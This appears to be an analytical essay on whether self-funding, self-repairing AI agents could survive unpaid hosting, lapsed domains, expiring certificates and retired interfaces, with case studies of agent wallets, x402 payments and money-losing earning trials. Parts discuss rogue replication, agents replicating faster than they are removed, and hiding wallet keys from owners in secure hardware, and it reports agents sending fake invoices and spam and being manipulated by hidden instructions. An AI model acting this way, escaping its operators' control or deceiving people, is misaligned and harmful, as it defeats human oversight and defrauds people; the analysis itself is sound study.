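# Whether self-funding, self-repairing AI agents would outlast the usual causes of software death

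## What usually stops software that nobody looks after?

Most programs on the internet depend on services that other parties supply for a limited time. A hosting company rents out the server by the month, a registrar leases the web address, usually by the year, and a certificate authority vouches for the site for a few months at a time. As long as a program has an owner, the owner pays the bills, renews the address and certificate, and patches the software. When the owner stops, the program sooner or later stops too, though nobody chose to end it. Environmental attrition is when unattended software stops because of its surroundings, such as through unpaid bills, expiries, withdrawn services or faults.

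Deliberate shutdown differs from attrition in that somebody decides a particular program should not run and acts on that decision. When a host deletes an account over an unpaid invoice, that is attrition, because its billing system applies the same rule to every customer. Retiring an interface is also attrition, because the company made a decision about a product and not about the programs that happened to use it. If a host reads a complaint about one customer's program and turns that program off, that is deliberate shutdown. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an automatic filter that closes accounts because they behave like bots.

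The distinction matters more now that some programs might be able to look after themselves. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in a loop, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a wallet. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that this ability to act sets agents apart from earlier generative models. An agent could in principle do the owner's chores. It would be self-funding if its own income covered all its running costs, with no subsidy from an operator or from people buying tokens, and self-repairing if it found and fixed its own faults without human help. The question is whether such an agent would escape attrition, in the sense of having a much longer expected life, not living forever. A program that lasts twenty years instead of one has escaped in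 this sense, even if something eventually stops it.

The agent would probably keep its money in a crypto wallet, which consists of software and a cryptographic key that lets whoever holds the key move digital money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, treat such wallets as a necessary building block because control depends on holding the key, not on an account tied to a verified person. Banks and many other businesses, by contrast, run KYC ("know your customer") checks to verify a customer's legal identity, and a program has no such identity of its own. The wallet might hold a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar and usually issued by a company. The agent can rent a language model from a company or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's permission. Bengio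 and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

### Seven ways a newsletter could stop

The legal scholar Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter. Software scrapes the web for articles, arranges them into an email, sends it to subscribers and handles payments through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together). Fagan sees no reason why the newsletter would stop if the record of who owns it went missing. That is a fair simplification in an article about property and tax, but it leaves out what usually happens to software that nobody looks after.

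The first risk is losing the server. According to a help page from March 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the owner of a suspended account 30 days to reinstate it before closing it. After another 60 days, AWS makes the closure permanent and deletes the account's contents. Liquid Web, another host, terminates an account and deletes all its server data once an invoice has gone unpaid for 28 days. According to DigitalOcean's *Late Payments*, from May 2026, the company first puts the account on hold, then powers down its servers, and then may delete them. DigitalOcean publishes no fixed timetable for these stages.

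Money solves most of this, and it doesn't have to come from a bank, since DigitalOcean accepts payment from a crypto wallet. But payment alone doesn't always restore service. AWS sometimes asks for more information before it reinstates an account, and DigitalOcean customers who clear a debt have to switch their servers back on by hand in a control panel. An agent that ran only on one of those servers would be off and could not do this.

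An agent may also have less leeway than the newsletter. DigitalOcean bills for ordinary servers after the month of use, but it requires credits or a positive prepaid balance for hosted AI models and managed agents, according to its *How to Pay Your Bill*. An agent that let this balance reach zero would lose its language model while its server, billed later, kept running. Besides hosting, Qu and colleagues count the model itself, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts among an agent's costs.

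The web address lapses next. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, sets minimum rules for generic endings such as .com. Its *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, whose current version has bound all registrars since August 2025, requires them to send reminders about a month and about a week before expiry, and another within five days after it. If nobody renews, the registrar must normally stop the name from working for at least the last eight days in which the holder can still renew it. The name also doesn't work during the 30-day redemption period that follows deletion. The website and email both fail. ICANN's *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know* explains that the outage is a last signal to the owner, but this is of little use if the software has no owner.

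Renewing a domain takes a modest sum and a person or program to read the email reminders. If the contact address is on the expiring domain, the last reminders may never arrive, so ICANN recommends adding a second address on a different domain. ICANN's policy also refers to the domain holder as an individual or entity, so a name is on record from the start.

Certificates expire much faster than domains. A web certificate is an electronic document that ties a cryptographic key to a site's identity, and browsers warn visitors away from sites without a valid one. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules. Its members adopted the current timetable in April 2025 through *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), with 25 issuers in favour, five abstaining and none opposed. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. The Forum's *Latest Baseline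 Requirements* cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will cut it to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* still gave the same dates on 9 November 2026. Issuers may reuse an earlier check that the customer controls the domain, but by 2029 only for 10 days.

A site that once needed a new certificate about once a year will then need about eight a year. The reasoning behind the CA/Browser Forum ballot is that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain or the key has changed hands. Issuers can revoke a bad certificate, but revocation works only if several parties act in time, while expiry requires no action. Browser makers and issuers chose expiry for that reliability, but it also creates a problem for a program with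 no owner to renew its certificate.

All this causes little trouble for software that renews its certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* notes that automation has become far more common since the non-profit issuer started in 2015. The CA/Browser Forum rules define an applicant as a natural person or legal entity, but the basic check is whether the applicant controls the domain, and software can pass it alone. In October 2025 the Forum approved a method that relies on one lasting entry in the domain's records, which would make unattended renewal easier. Other credentials can be harder to renew. Some programs use a certificate to log in to other servers, and Let's Encrypt (2026) set 8 July 2026 as the last day existing users could get a certificate of that kind.

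Suppose the newsletter sends its articles to an outside AI service for summaries, and the supplier withdraws that service. OpenAI (2025) gave a year's notice that it would withdraw its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, and OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that it ended on 26 August 2026. Software that used it had to move to a newer interface, the Responses API. Paying more would not have helped, because OpenAI no longer offers the old interface to anybody. A year is also fairly generous notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that developers using Agent Builder, another tool for making agents, were told on 3 June 2026 that it would close on 30 November. The remedy is to rewrite the code or find another supplier, and much the same is true when a company retires the AI model itself.

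Outdated dependencies do their damage less visibly. A dependency is any outside code, format or convention that a program relies on, and it can change while every service the program uses stays open. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives an example. Its default certificates last 90 days, so a program that renews on a fixed 60-day schedule has had 30 days to spare. From 10 February 2027 new certificates will last 64 days, which leaves four days to spare. From 16 February 2028 they will last 45 days, and the program will then spend 15 days out of every 60 without a valid certificate. The first gap would open in April or May 2028, even if the software had worked for years and nobody had changed its code. Support for older cryptography also ends. The CA/Browser Forum ended the last permitted uses of SHA-1, an old method of fingerprinting data, in certificates and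 revocation lists on 15 September 2026. Avoiding such failures takes technical skill and some attention to announcements, but hardly any money.

Inactivity rules are the easiest to satisfy. Since 1 December 2023, Google's policy has allowed it to delete an account and everything in it after two years without use. Using the account now and then is enough to prevent this, but an account that exists only to receive a registrar's reminders, and that nobody opens, is easy to lose. The seven causes are not independent, because losing that account can lead to other failures. The reminders bounce, the domain may lapse, and without the domain the certificate cannot renew.

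Unrepaired faults follow no schedule. A disk fills up, an odd article crashes the program that reads it, or a restart leaves a process hanging. In ordinary software, such a fault stays until a person fixes it. An agent might fix it, but agents also introduce faults of their own. Qu and colleagues noted in April 2026 that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through later steps, and that attempts at self-improvement can break behaviour that used to work.

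What it takes to avoid each cause varies a good deal:

| Cause | Dated rule or schedule | Money | Technical skill | Substitute supplier | Recognised legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid hosting | AWS, March 2026: closure 30 days after suspension, permanent 60 days later | Yes, regularly | Little | Useful if the host refuses payment or custom | Depends on the host |
| Lapsed domain | ICANN, version binding since August 2025: reminders, cut-off, 30-day redemption | Yes, a little | Little | Another registrar, if arranged before expiry | A named holder on the record |
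| Expired certificate or key | CA/Browser Forum: maximum of 200 days since March 2026, 100 from March 2027, 47 from March 2029 | Little or none | Yes, for automatic renewal | Another issuer | Not for a basic web certificate, in practice |
| Retired interface | OpenAI: Assistants API ended 26 August 2026 | Does not keep the old interface open | Yes | Often | If the new supplier asks for it |
| Outdated dependency | Let’s Encrypt: 45-day certificates from 16 February 2028 defeat 60-day renewal | Little | Yes | Sometimes, as replacement code | No |
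| Inactivity rule | Google: deletion possible after two years, since December 2023 | No | Very little | Rarely | Not while the login works |
| Unrepaired fault | No schedule | Some, for retries and spare capacity | Yes, continually | Sometimes | No |

Most of the problems in the table take money or skill to fix. Fewer require a legal identity, but suppliers tend to ask for one when a customer opens a new account, and switching suppliers usually means opening a new account. An agent could therefore have the money and skill to replace a service but be unable to sign up for the new one.

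### Three kinds of unsupervised agent

How an agent came to be unsupervised affects how much of this it faces and what resources it has. Some people openly launch agents that are meant to support themselves. Qu and colleagues call the finished form a self-sovereign agent and suggest that somebody might release one for profit or as an open-ended experiment. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point to Spore.fun, a 2024 project whose agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, create successor agents and launch tokens to pay their way. Income from the tokens does not count as self-funding if it is really a subsidy from the buyers. Before stepping back, the person who launches such an agent can give it a head start by opening the accounts, passing the identity checks and putting in some money.

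Other agents lose their owner. The owner may die or lose the keys, or may be a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that manages shared funds through votes on a blockchain) whose members drift away. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain cannot die this way and can only go bankrupt. In their account, it freezes when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction, and anybody can revive it decades later by topping up the wallet. Their work is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and the claim seems right only for the parts of the agent that are on the blockchain or on services that outlast the freeze. A top-up will not bring back a server whose contents AWS has deleted, or a domain that a stranger has since registered. An agent that loses its owner does still have working accounts in the owner's name, which may keep it running for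 quite a while, until a payment card expires or a supplier asks the owner to confirm something.

The last kind has escaped control, as in rogue replication, where an AI system copies itself and obtains resources without anyone controlling it. Such an agent has no willing sponsor to lend it a legal identity, so unless it steals or borrows one, it must get through every sign-up form without one. Its former operator, and any host that discovers what it is running, would also have reason to shut it down. An escaped agent could therefore face deliberate shutdown even if it paid every bill and renewed every certificate on time, a risk that a harmless orphaned newsletter may never face.

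## Can an agent hold and spend money on its own?

Opening a crypto wallet doesn't require anyone's agreement, unlike opening a bank account. The wallet software picks a very large random number, the private key, and computes a public address from it. Anyone can send money to that address. To move money out, the software writes a short message naming the amount and the recipient, and signs it with the key. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money, then update the ledger. This check is the same whether a person or a program signed, so an AI agent with access to the key can spend without a bank account, a card or a name. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mostly by members of the cryptocurrency research initiative IC3, says that owning a bitcoin just means that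 a correctly signed message on the blockchain names your address as the recipient.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a review of 317 works, contrasts private keys with the credentials that software normally uses. A company can narrow or revoke the credential it gave a customer's program. A private key is closer to cash because nobody can revoke it. This helps an agent without an owner, because the key does not expire and no bank can close the account when the owner dies. But it also makes mistakes permanent. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them and signs away its savings, no bank can reverse the payment, and the agent can't pay its next hosting bill.

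Owners can limit this risk by not giving the agent full control. Algithami's classification ranges from agents that only read the blockchain, through agents that propose transactions or act on delegated authority, to agents that sign for themselves. Some newer wallets separate the right to approve a payment from possession of the key, so an owner can set rules such as a daily spending cap. Other designs split the key among several parties, so a thief needs more than one share. These precautions make sense while the owner is around, but they could cause the agent to fail after the owner disappears, for example if a new hosting price exceeds the cap and nobody else has the authority to raise the cap.

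### Buying something with x402

Money in a wallet is useful only if sellers accept it. x402 is a protocol that lets a web server charge for a single request. Its name comes from HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate, which reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", for pages that cost money. Allen and colleagues explain that small payments for web pages never caught on because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can make that decision quickly, under a policy its owner sets once. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has handed the protocol to the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) declared operational on 14 July.

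Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the forecast from the server, without logging in.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of terms. Spark's *x402* gives the contents as the price, the token to pay in, the blockchain network and the recipient's address. No money has moved yet.
3. The agent's wallet signs a message that fixes the amount, token, recipient and network, along with an expiry time and a number that works only once. The private key stays inside the wallet, as the slides for OSS Korea's *x402* (2026) point out. The agent then repeats its request with the signature attached.
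4. The server checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. It can do both jobs itself or use a third party called a facilitator, which according to Cloudflare never holds the money.
5. Once the payment has settled, the server sends the forecast and a receipt with the transaction's identifier.

The process takes two exchanges between agent and server. Polygon, a blockchain project that runs its own facilitators, says the buyer needs no sign-up, API key or contract. The signature covers one transfer to one recipient, so a dishonest server cannot use it to take more. The agent does not need a second currency for network fees, because on Ethereum-type blockchains someone else can submit the signed transfer and pay the fee. Most of the money moved this way is in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze.

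An agent paying this way has less protection than a card customer. In the sequence above, the server collects the payment before it delivers, and blockchain payments are final, so an agent that pays and gets nothing can't dispute the charge with a card company. Losing the payment hardly matters for a one-cent forecast, but it would for a month of hosting.

It is unclear how much agents use x402. CryptoRank's *Race for “Machine Economy” heats up* lists Google, Microsoft, AWS, Visa and Mastercard among its backers. The article's machine-written summary, which is not strong evidence, gives about 13.7 million transactions in one week of November 2025 and between roughly 29,000 and 1.1 million a week in 2026. Those totals do not separate agents from people testing the system. Some sellers of the things an agent needs most do accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API,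 which sell access to language models.

### Whose money, whose key, whose servers

Several projects have already given agents wallets. They differ in how much of the setup would remain if the people behind it left.

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets went live on x402 in February 2026, according to CryptoRank. Coinbase provides only a wallet, so whoever sets up the agent must supply its first money and arrange a model and a server. An agent that pays through this wallet depends on Coinbase continuing to offer it, much as programs built on the Assistants API depended on OpenAI.

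Conway Research's *Automaton*, a more ambitious attempt, is an open-source program for running an agent that must pay its own running costs. On its first run, the program creates an Ethereum wallet, uses it to sign in and obtain an API key, and asks its creator for a name, some starting instructions and the creator's own address. The agent then repeatedly chooses actions and checks the results. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. It can also edit its own code and start a "child" agent with a separate wallet.

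A new agent's wallet is empty, although Conway Research advertises the agent as needing no human operator. The creator's toolkit includes a command for depositing money, and a parent agent makes the first deposit into its child's wallet, so the funds of a whole family of agents may trace back to one person's deposit. The creator can also read the agent's logs and has the right to audit every change to its code. The agent's own software generates the wallet's key, but a creator who runs the program on a personal computer could presumably copy it.

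Automaton relies on Conway Cloud for servers. Conway Cloud rents out Linux machines, sells access to models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, registers domains and takes stablecoins, all without a human account. This deals with several of the newsletter's problems, but if Conway Cloud closed, an agent would lose its server, its models and its means of registering a domain at once. Conway Cloud also seems to be a small operation. Automaton's creator says in a note to users that he has bought more physical servers and will expand model capacity next.

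Spore.fun's agents fund themselves by launching tokens and selling them to strangers. Qu and colleagues attribute the project to Phala, and Hu and Fangting say it runs on a blockchain whose machines have trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that can hide keys and code even from the machine's operator. In this setup, an agent can hold its own key without the person who launched it having a copy. The agents still depend on those machines and on buyers for their tokens. Hu and Fangting cite observations of the project in which some agents survived and others died out under market pressure. Qu and colleagues consider agents of this type fragile because most have one source of income, typically the sale of novelty tokens, and a platform can cut it off by changing its rules.

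The best-known purchase by an agent involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. On 11 February 2026, Roland Bewick, a developer at the bitcoin wallet company Alby, announced that his OpenClaw bot had set up a second bot. According to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw*, the first bot, Molty21, rented a server from LNVPS and bought model credits from PayPerQ, paying with an Alby wallet. The new bot, AuTomek, then started working on Alby's marketing. PayPerQ called it the first documented case of an agent buying its credits unaided. According to the notes for the podcast episode *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, in which Bewick describes the project, the payments went over Lightning, a network for fast, small bitcoin payments, and neither seller required identity checks.

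Bewick's bot, Molty21, started with resources that someone gave it. In the recipe that Cryptoast quotes, somebody gives a bot a bitcoin wallet and a language model, and the bot can then obtain the rest. Molty21 probably had permission to spend from a wallet that Bewick controlled, without holding the wallet's main key. Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw* recommends that the owner run the wallet and create a connection secret for the agent, with an optional monthly budget, and Cryptoast mentions the same connection method.

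The evidence comes largely from interested parties. Cryptoast based its article on a post by Alby, which makes the wallet, and AuTomek wrote that post. PayPerQ's confirmation helps, although PayPerQ also gains from the publicity. There is little reason to doubt the purchases happened, since each step is technically simple. But keeping a server is much harder than buying one, and AuTomek would have to earn money and renew its own hosting to count as self-funding.

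People have a reason to keep some control over an agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the money when an agent copies itself. Each copy can keep everything it earns in its own wallet. All the copies can share one wallet with the developer, who can then stop them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy can keep a private wallet for its running costs and pay part of any surplus, as a kind of tax, into a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. An agent with a shared wallet might keep running after its developer lost interest in it, but anyone who inherited or stole the developer's key could still withdraw the shared funds.

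### Hiding the key from the owner

On an ordinary rented server, an administrator with enough access can read the key from the machine's memory or files and take the money. A trusted execution environment prevents this by having the agent's program generate the key and do all its signing inside a protected part of the processor, so the key never appears outside. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the code it is running. According to Hu and Fangting, nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the key, look at the agent's internal state or sign in its place. The agent would still have its funds even if its owner lost interest or wanted the money back.

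Allen and colleagues note that users of this protection have to trust the manufacturer to have built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its secret key, and that attackers may break the hardware even if the cryptography is sound. An attestation identifies code by a fingerprint, so outsiders who have never seen the code learn little from it. The operator can still turn the machine off.

Sealing the key also creates new ways for an agent to fail. If the only copy of the key is inside a machine that the host retires, the money stays on the ledger and nobody can ever spend it. Self-repair is also difficult because an attestation covers only one version of the code, so an agent that rewrites itself no longer matches the version that other parties checked. Somebody has to decide in advance which new versions may use the old key. If the rule is too strict, the agent cannot fix its own bugs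 without losing access to its money, and if it is too loose, an attacker's version could use the key.

### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Companies that build wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and survive by itself. Allen and colleagues call this a misconception and attribute it to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for systems that act on their own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following prewritten rules, which Allen and colleagues call intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers use it for programs that resist tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is execution autonomy. A simple smart contract that releases a payment on a fixed date has a lot of execution autonomy but no intelligence. Today's agents are closer to the reverse, since they choose their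 own steps but run on servers that an administrator can switch off.

On this view, a wallet automates payment, so the agent can pay without a person approving each transaction. It does not improve the model's judgement or make the server harder to shut down. Allen and colleagues add that automated payment does not require a blockchain, because agents already use conventional financial services through software. They acknowledge that blockchains have one real advantage, which is that the network treats an agent's payment like anyone else's.

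Qu and colleagues call the wallet a necessary building block, which is mostly compatible with Allen and colleagues' argument, because a wallet can be necessary without being enough. In Qu and colleagues' four-stage scheme, an agent at the second stage controls its funds and covers its costs, yet it stops when somebody shuts down its one server, however much money it has. The disagreement begins at the third stage, where the agent spends its money on more servers and installs copies of itself on them. The line of copies continues as long as new ones start faster than other people remove old ones. An agent that could do this would gain some execution autonomy from its wallet. Allen and colleagues are right about a single agent on a single server, but their argument does not rule out this indirect route.

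"Necessary" is also a little too strong. An escaped agent needs money it can control without a legal identity, but an orphaned or sponsored agent can keep paying with a card or account in a person's name. A wallet lets these agents continue paying after the card expires.

Automation is more useful against attrition than one might conclude from Allen and colleagues' argument. An agent that fails because of an unpaid bill needed to be able to pay on time without human approval. Resistance to shutdown would not have saved it, because nobody was trying to stop it. A funded wallet could therefore deal with most of the danger from unpaid hosting and lapsed domains, provided that suppliers accept its money. Execution autonomy becomes important when a host, a former operator or a government wants to shut the agent down.

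### Who is signing?

Many crypto projects already advertise agents that manage money by themselves. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) checked how accurate these claims are, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. They started with more than 1,900 projects labelled as AI and found 1,035 that presented themselves as AI agents for trading or investment. They then picked ten of these for closer study, favouring the largest of each type.

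Only three of the ten (Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) actively traded with pooled funds. Two others placed users' money in passive, interest-earning schemes, and the remaining five gave advice or simulated trades. One of the advisers, TrueNorth, could trade from a user's wallet, but only after the user had approved the trade. For all ten, the starting capital came from token buyers, users' wallets or the companies behind the projects, rather than from an agent's earnings. One agent, Truth Terminal, also received money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

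Four of the projects had public wallet addresses, so anyone could look up their transactions, but Yu and colleagues could not establish for any of the four that software had made the trades without a person stepping in. Agents can use wallets because the blockchain requires only a valid key to sign a transaction, but for the same reason it has no record of who or what used the key. Open-source code does not show whether a person was involved either. ElizaOS, the framework behind Eliza, is public, but its trading functions come from optional plug-ins, and outsiders cannot see how the operator of a particular agent has configured them.

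Yu and colleagues also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and to Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. The Virtuals team said that most of these were basic connections to other services and that there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". This admission probably deserves more weight than the platform's marketing, since the team has an incentive to overstate what the agents can do.

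Still, ten hand-picked projects are not a representative sample, and a failure to verify that an agent acted autonomously does not prove that a person was controlling it. The study period also ended before the stronger models of 2026 came out. The study therefore leaves open whether agents can trade unaided, but it does show that a wallet with many transactions is poor evidence that an agent acts independently or supports itself.

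Yu and colleagues suggest getting better evidence from signed records that link each decision to a trade, or from running the agent in a trusted execution environment so that outsiders can check which code controls the key. Even then, a person could steer the agent through the messages it reads, so observers would need to know where the agent's instructions came from as well as what signed the payment.

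## Do agents earn more than they cost to run?

A wallet lets an agent pay its bills only while there is money in it. Qu and colleagues express the condition for self-funding as an inequality, which compares income and costs over the same period, such as a day or a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference is the cost of running the language model. Failed attempts are a separate term because an agent pays for the model's output even when that output is useless. An agent that completes one job in five has to cover the cost of all five from a single fee.

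An agent that doesn't meet this condition lives off its reserve. Its runway, meaning the time until the money is gone, is:

runway = reserve ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

With $100 in the wallet, costs of $5 a day and income of $3 a day, an agent has fifty days.

The condition covers only averages, so an agent that meets it can still run out of money after a run of bad days. Suppose the agent's average daily surplus is m, its daily results vary independently with standard deviation s, and its reserve is B. The chance that it ever runs out is then roughly e^(−2mB/s²). For an average surplus of $1, a standard deviation of $20 and a reserve of $200, that is 37%. Doubling the reserve lowers it to 14%. If the average surplus is zero, the agent eventually runs out, however much it started with. Qu and colleagues also want the agent to keep a reserve against bad luck and failures.

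### A month with a real bill

In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an AI agent a server, a wallet holding 21.50 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) and the single job of paying for itself. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned 1.11 USDC, according to the developer's proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects. This figure comes from the blockchain because the developer had found an error in a spreadsheet. The server cost an estimated $10 a day.

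The wallet grew only because the developer paid for the server. If the agent had paid, it would have lost about $9.96 a day, and 21.50 USDC would have lasted a little over two days.

The developer writes that income was roughly 125 times too low. This doesn't match the other numbers, since thirty days of server time at $10 a day comes to $300, about 270 times what the agent earned. A factor of 125 would fit a total bill of about $139, or two weeks of server time. On either figure, the agent earned far less than it cost to run, and the gap is wider if the model is billed separately from the server.

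The agent's work seems to have been decent. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are tasks posted with a reward, and nobody rejected any of them, though some may never have been judged. It won first place twice, once against 128 people. Even so, it earned $1.11, or about two cents per submission.

All of the income came from bounties that people had posted. The agent also offered 12 programs on Apify, a marketplace for web automation tools, but they attracted no users. So the developer looked for buyers elsewhere, starting with the registry of services that accept x402, the pay-per-request protocol. On 21 August, the registry had 15,155 listings, which together had earned about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift card seller accounted for 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month.

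Without the gift card seller, about $10,000 remains for some 15,000 listings, or less than 70 cents each. That would cover the server bills of 34 agents at $300 a month each. Even a large number of transactions can add up to little money, since a million one-cent payments total only $10,000. The registry also shrank to 14,441 listings by 31 August, although ten days is too short to establish a trend. On OpenTask, another marketplace, the developer found 290 agents offering their services but no contracts in its history.

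The census is stronger evidence than the agent's own earnings because it covers every seller in the registry. The developer admits that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents in general are unable to cover their running costs or whether this one just wasn't good enough. The proposal's author is requesting $8,000 to continue the work and so has an interest in making the question look worth studying, but anyone can check the wallet.

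### Other public ledgers

Some agents are much cheaper to run. On a platform called build or die, each agent spends from a prepaid deposit, and the platform shuts it down 24 hours after the deposit runs out unless its owner adds money. The platform issues a warning when the balance would last less than three days at the agent's spending rate, and treats less than one day as critical. The platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight public agents that had spent the most by April. Together they had spent $51.73 in 37 days, or about 17 cents a day each. They keep costs down by waking about eleven times a day instead of running continuously.

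These agents sell small pieces of data, such as cryptocurrency prices, often for a cent a call. The page lists six services with 119 calls in total, which would bring in $1.19 at a cent each. One agent, which tracks transfers between blockchains, had sold 32 cents' worth of calls and spent $6.96. The eight deposits range from $15.00 to $15.31. For the three agents that also appear in the list of services, the amount above $15 matches their sales almost exactly. If the same is true of the others, the eight agents had earned about a dollar in total.

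According to "build or die", many agents earn money, and any that covers its costs can run indefinitely. None of the eight agents came close to covering its costs. But at 17 cents a day, a $15 deposit lasts nearly three months, so these agents would run far longer than the one in the Manifund trial, even though they are no closer to supporting themselves.

The AI agent samiopenlife gives a third set of accounts in its blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. It reports a budget of $30 a day for inference and one paid contract, to build a bot, in the second week. The agent then tried five ways to find readers or work, and all failed. Two publishing sites suspended its accounts without giving a reason, and a third limited how often it could post. Clients on one job market rejected every bid, and no work appeared on another. Lack of skill, lack of demand and refusal by platforms could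 each explain part of this. The post ends by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays, and nobody has audited its figures.

codekk's *AI Daily Digest* (2026) reports a shorter trial with more money, in which Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 each, a Mac mini and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They made nothing and used up about $3,200, including about $2,800 on inference, or about $130 per model per day. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers fake invoices for $12,431 after an email service limited its messages, Grok 4.5 sent spam to job seekers, and Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours. Three days is not long to find a first customer, so the trial is better evidence of how quickly an agent can spend money than of whether it could build a business.

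Shops have at least brought in some income. Anthropic's *Project Deal* mentions an earlier experiment, Project Vend, in which the company had its model Claude run a small business from its office. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in business, helped set up an AI-run vending machine. The machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI to give away all the stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

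The store in that headline is Andon Market, which Andon Labs opened on 1 April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages the staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop took in roughly $20,000 in about five months, while the AI alone cost about $20,000. Even if premises, stock and labour had been free, the shop's revenue would only just have covered the cost of the AI.

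Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the rent on Luna's store at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. It also says Luna is down $62,000, whereas etailment reports that a little over $60,000 is left. Entrepreneur may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss, since etailment puts the fall in the budget at just under 40%. But rent and the AI bill, minus sales, would account for a fall of that size even without wages or stock, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the costs from other funds, which would make the real loss larger than the fall in the budget.

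Some of the loss comes from poor management. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. People also do much of the work behind the scenes. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* notes that Andon Labs helped with permits and formally employs the staff. Andon Labs also had to prompt Luna to look up the shop's attendance policy before Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

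A café in Stockholm is a possible counterexample, though its busy first two weeks aren't strong evidence of profit. Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, the lease and a budget, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on the café two weeks later. A café run by an AI attracts curious customers, and a good start may not cover rent and wages for a year.

| Trial | Length | Income | Running cost | Cost per dollar earned |
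|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | About 30 days | $1.11 | About $300 for the server | About $270 |
| build or die, eight agents | 37 days | About $1, inferred from deposits | $51.73 | About $50 |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $50 | About $2,370 | About $47 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | 3 days | None | About $3,200 | No income |
| Andon Market | About five months | About $20,000 in sales | At least $57,500 for rent and AI | At least $2.90 |

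Andon Market came by far the closest to earning more than it cost to run, but it also had the most human help, plenty of press coverage and walk-in customers.

These trials are few, and the people who ran them chose to publish. Someone whose agent makes steady money has a good reason to keep quiet, since others could copy the method, while reporting a failure gives nothing away and may help win a grant or donations. The public record therefore probably leaves out the best results. But build or die would benefit from advertising a profitable agent, and its page doesn't show one, although it picked the eight agents for their spending, not their profits.

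### What if the customers are guaranteed?

An agent can fail to earn money because its work is bad or because nobody wants to buy that work, and we mostly can't tell which from the trials above. Simulations and benchmarks supply the customers, so we can use them to separate the two causes.

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent has to handle stock, prices, dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refunds, and that its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. A web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for GPT-5.4, neither of which is among the newest models. It also reports that a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Tokens are the word fragments that companies charge for when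 they sell access to language models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's newest models. At that price a run's output would cost $2,400 to $4,000, so earnings of this size could plausibly cover the cost of running a model.

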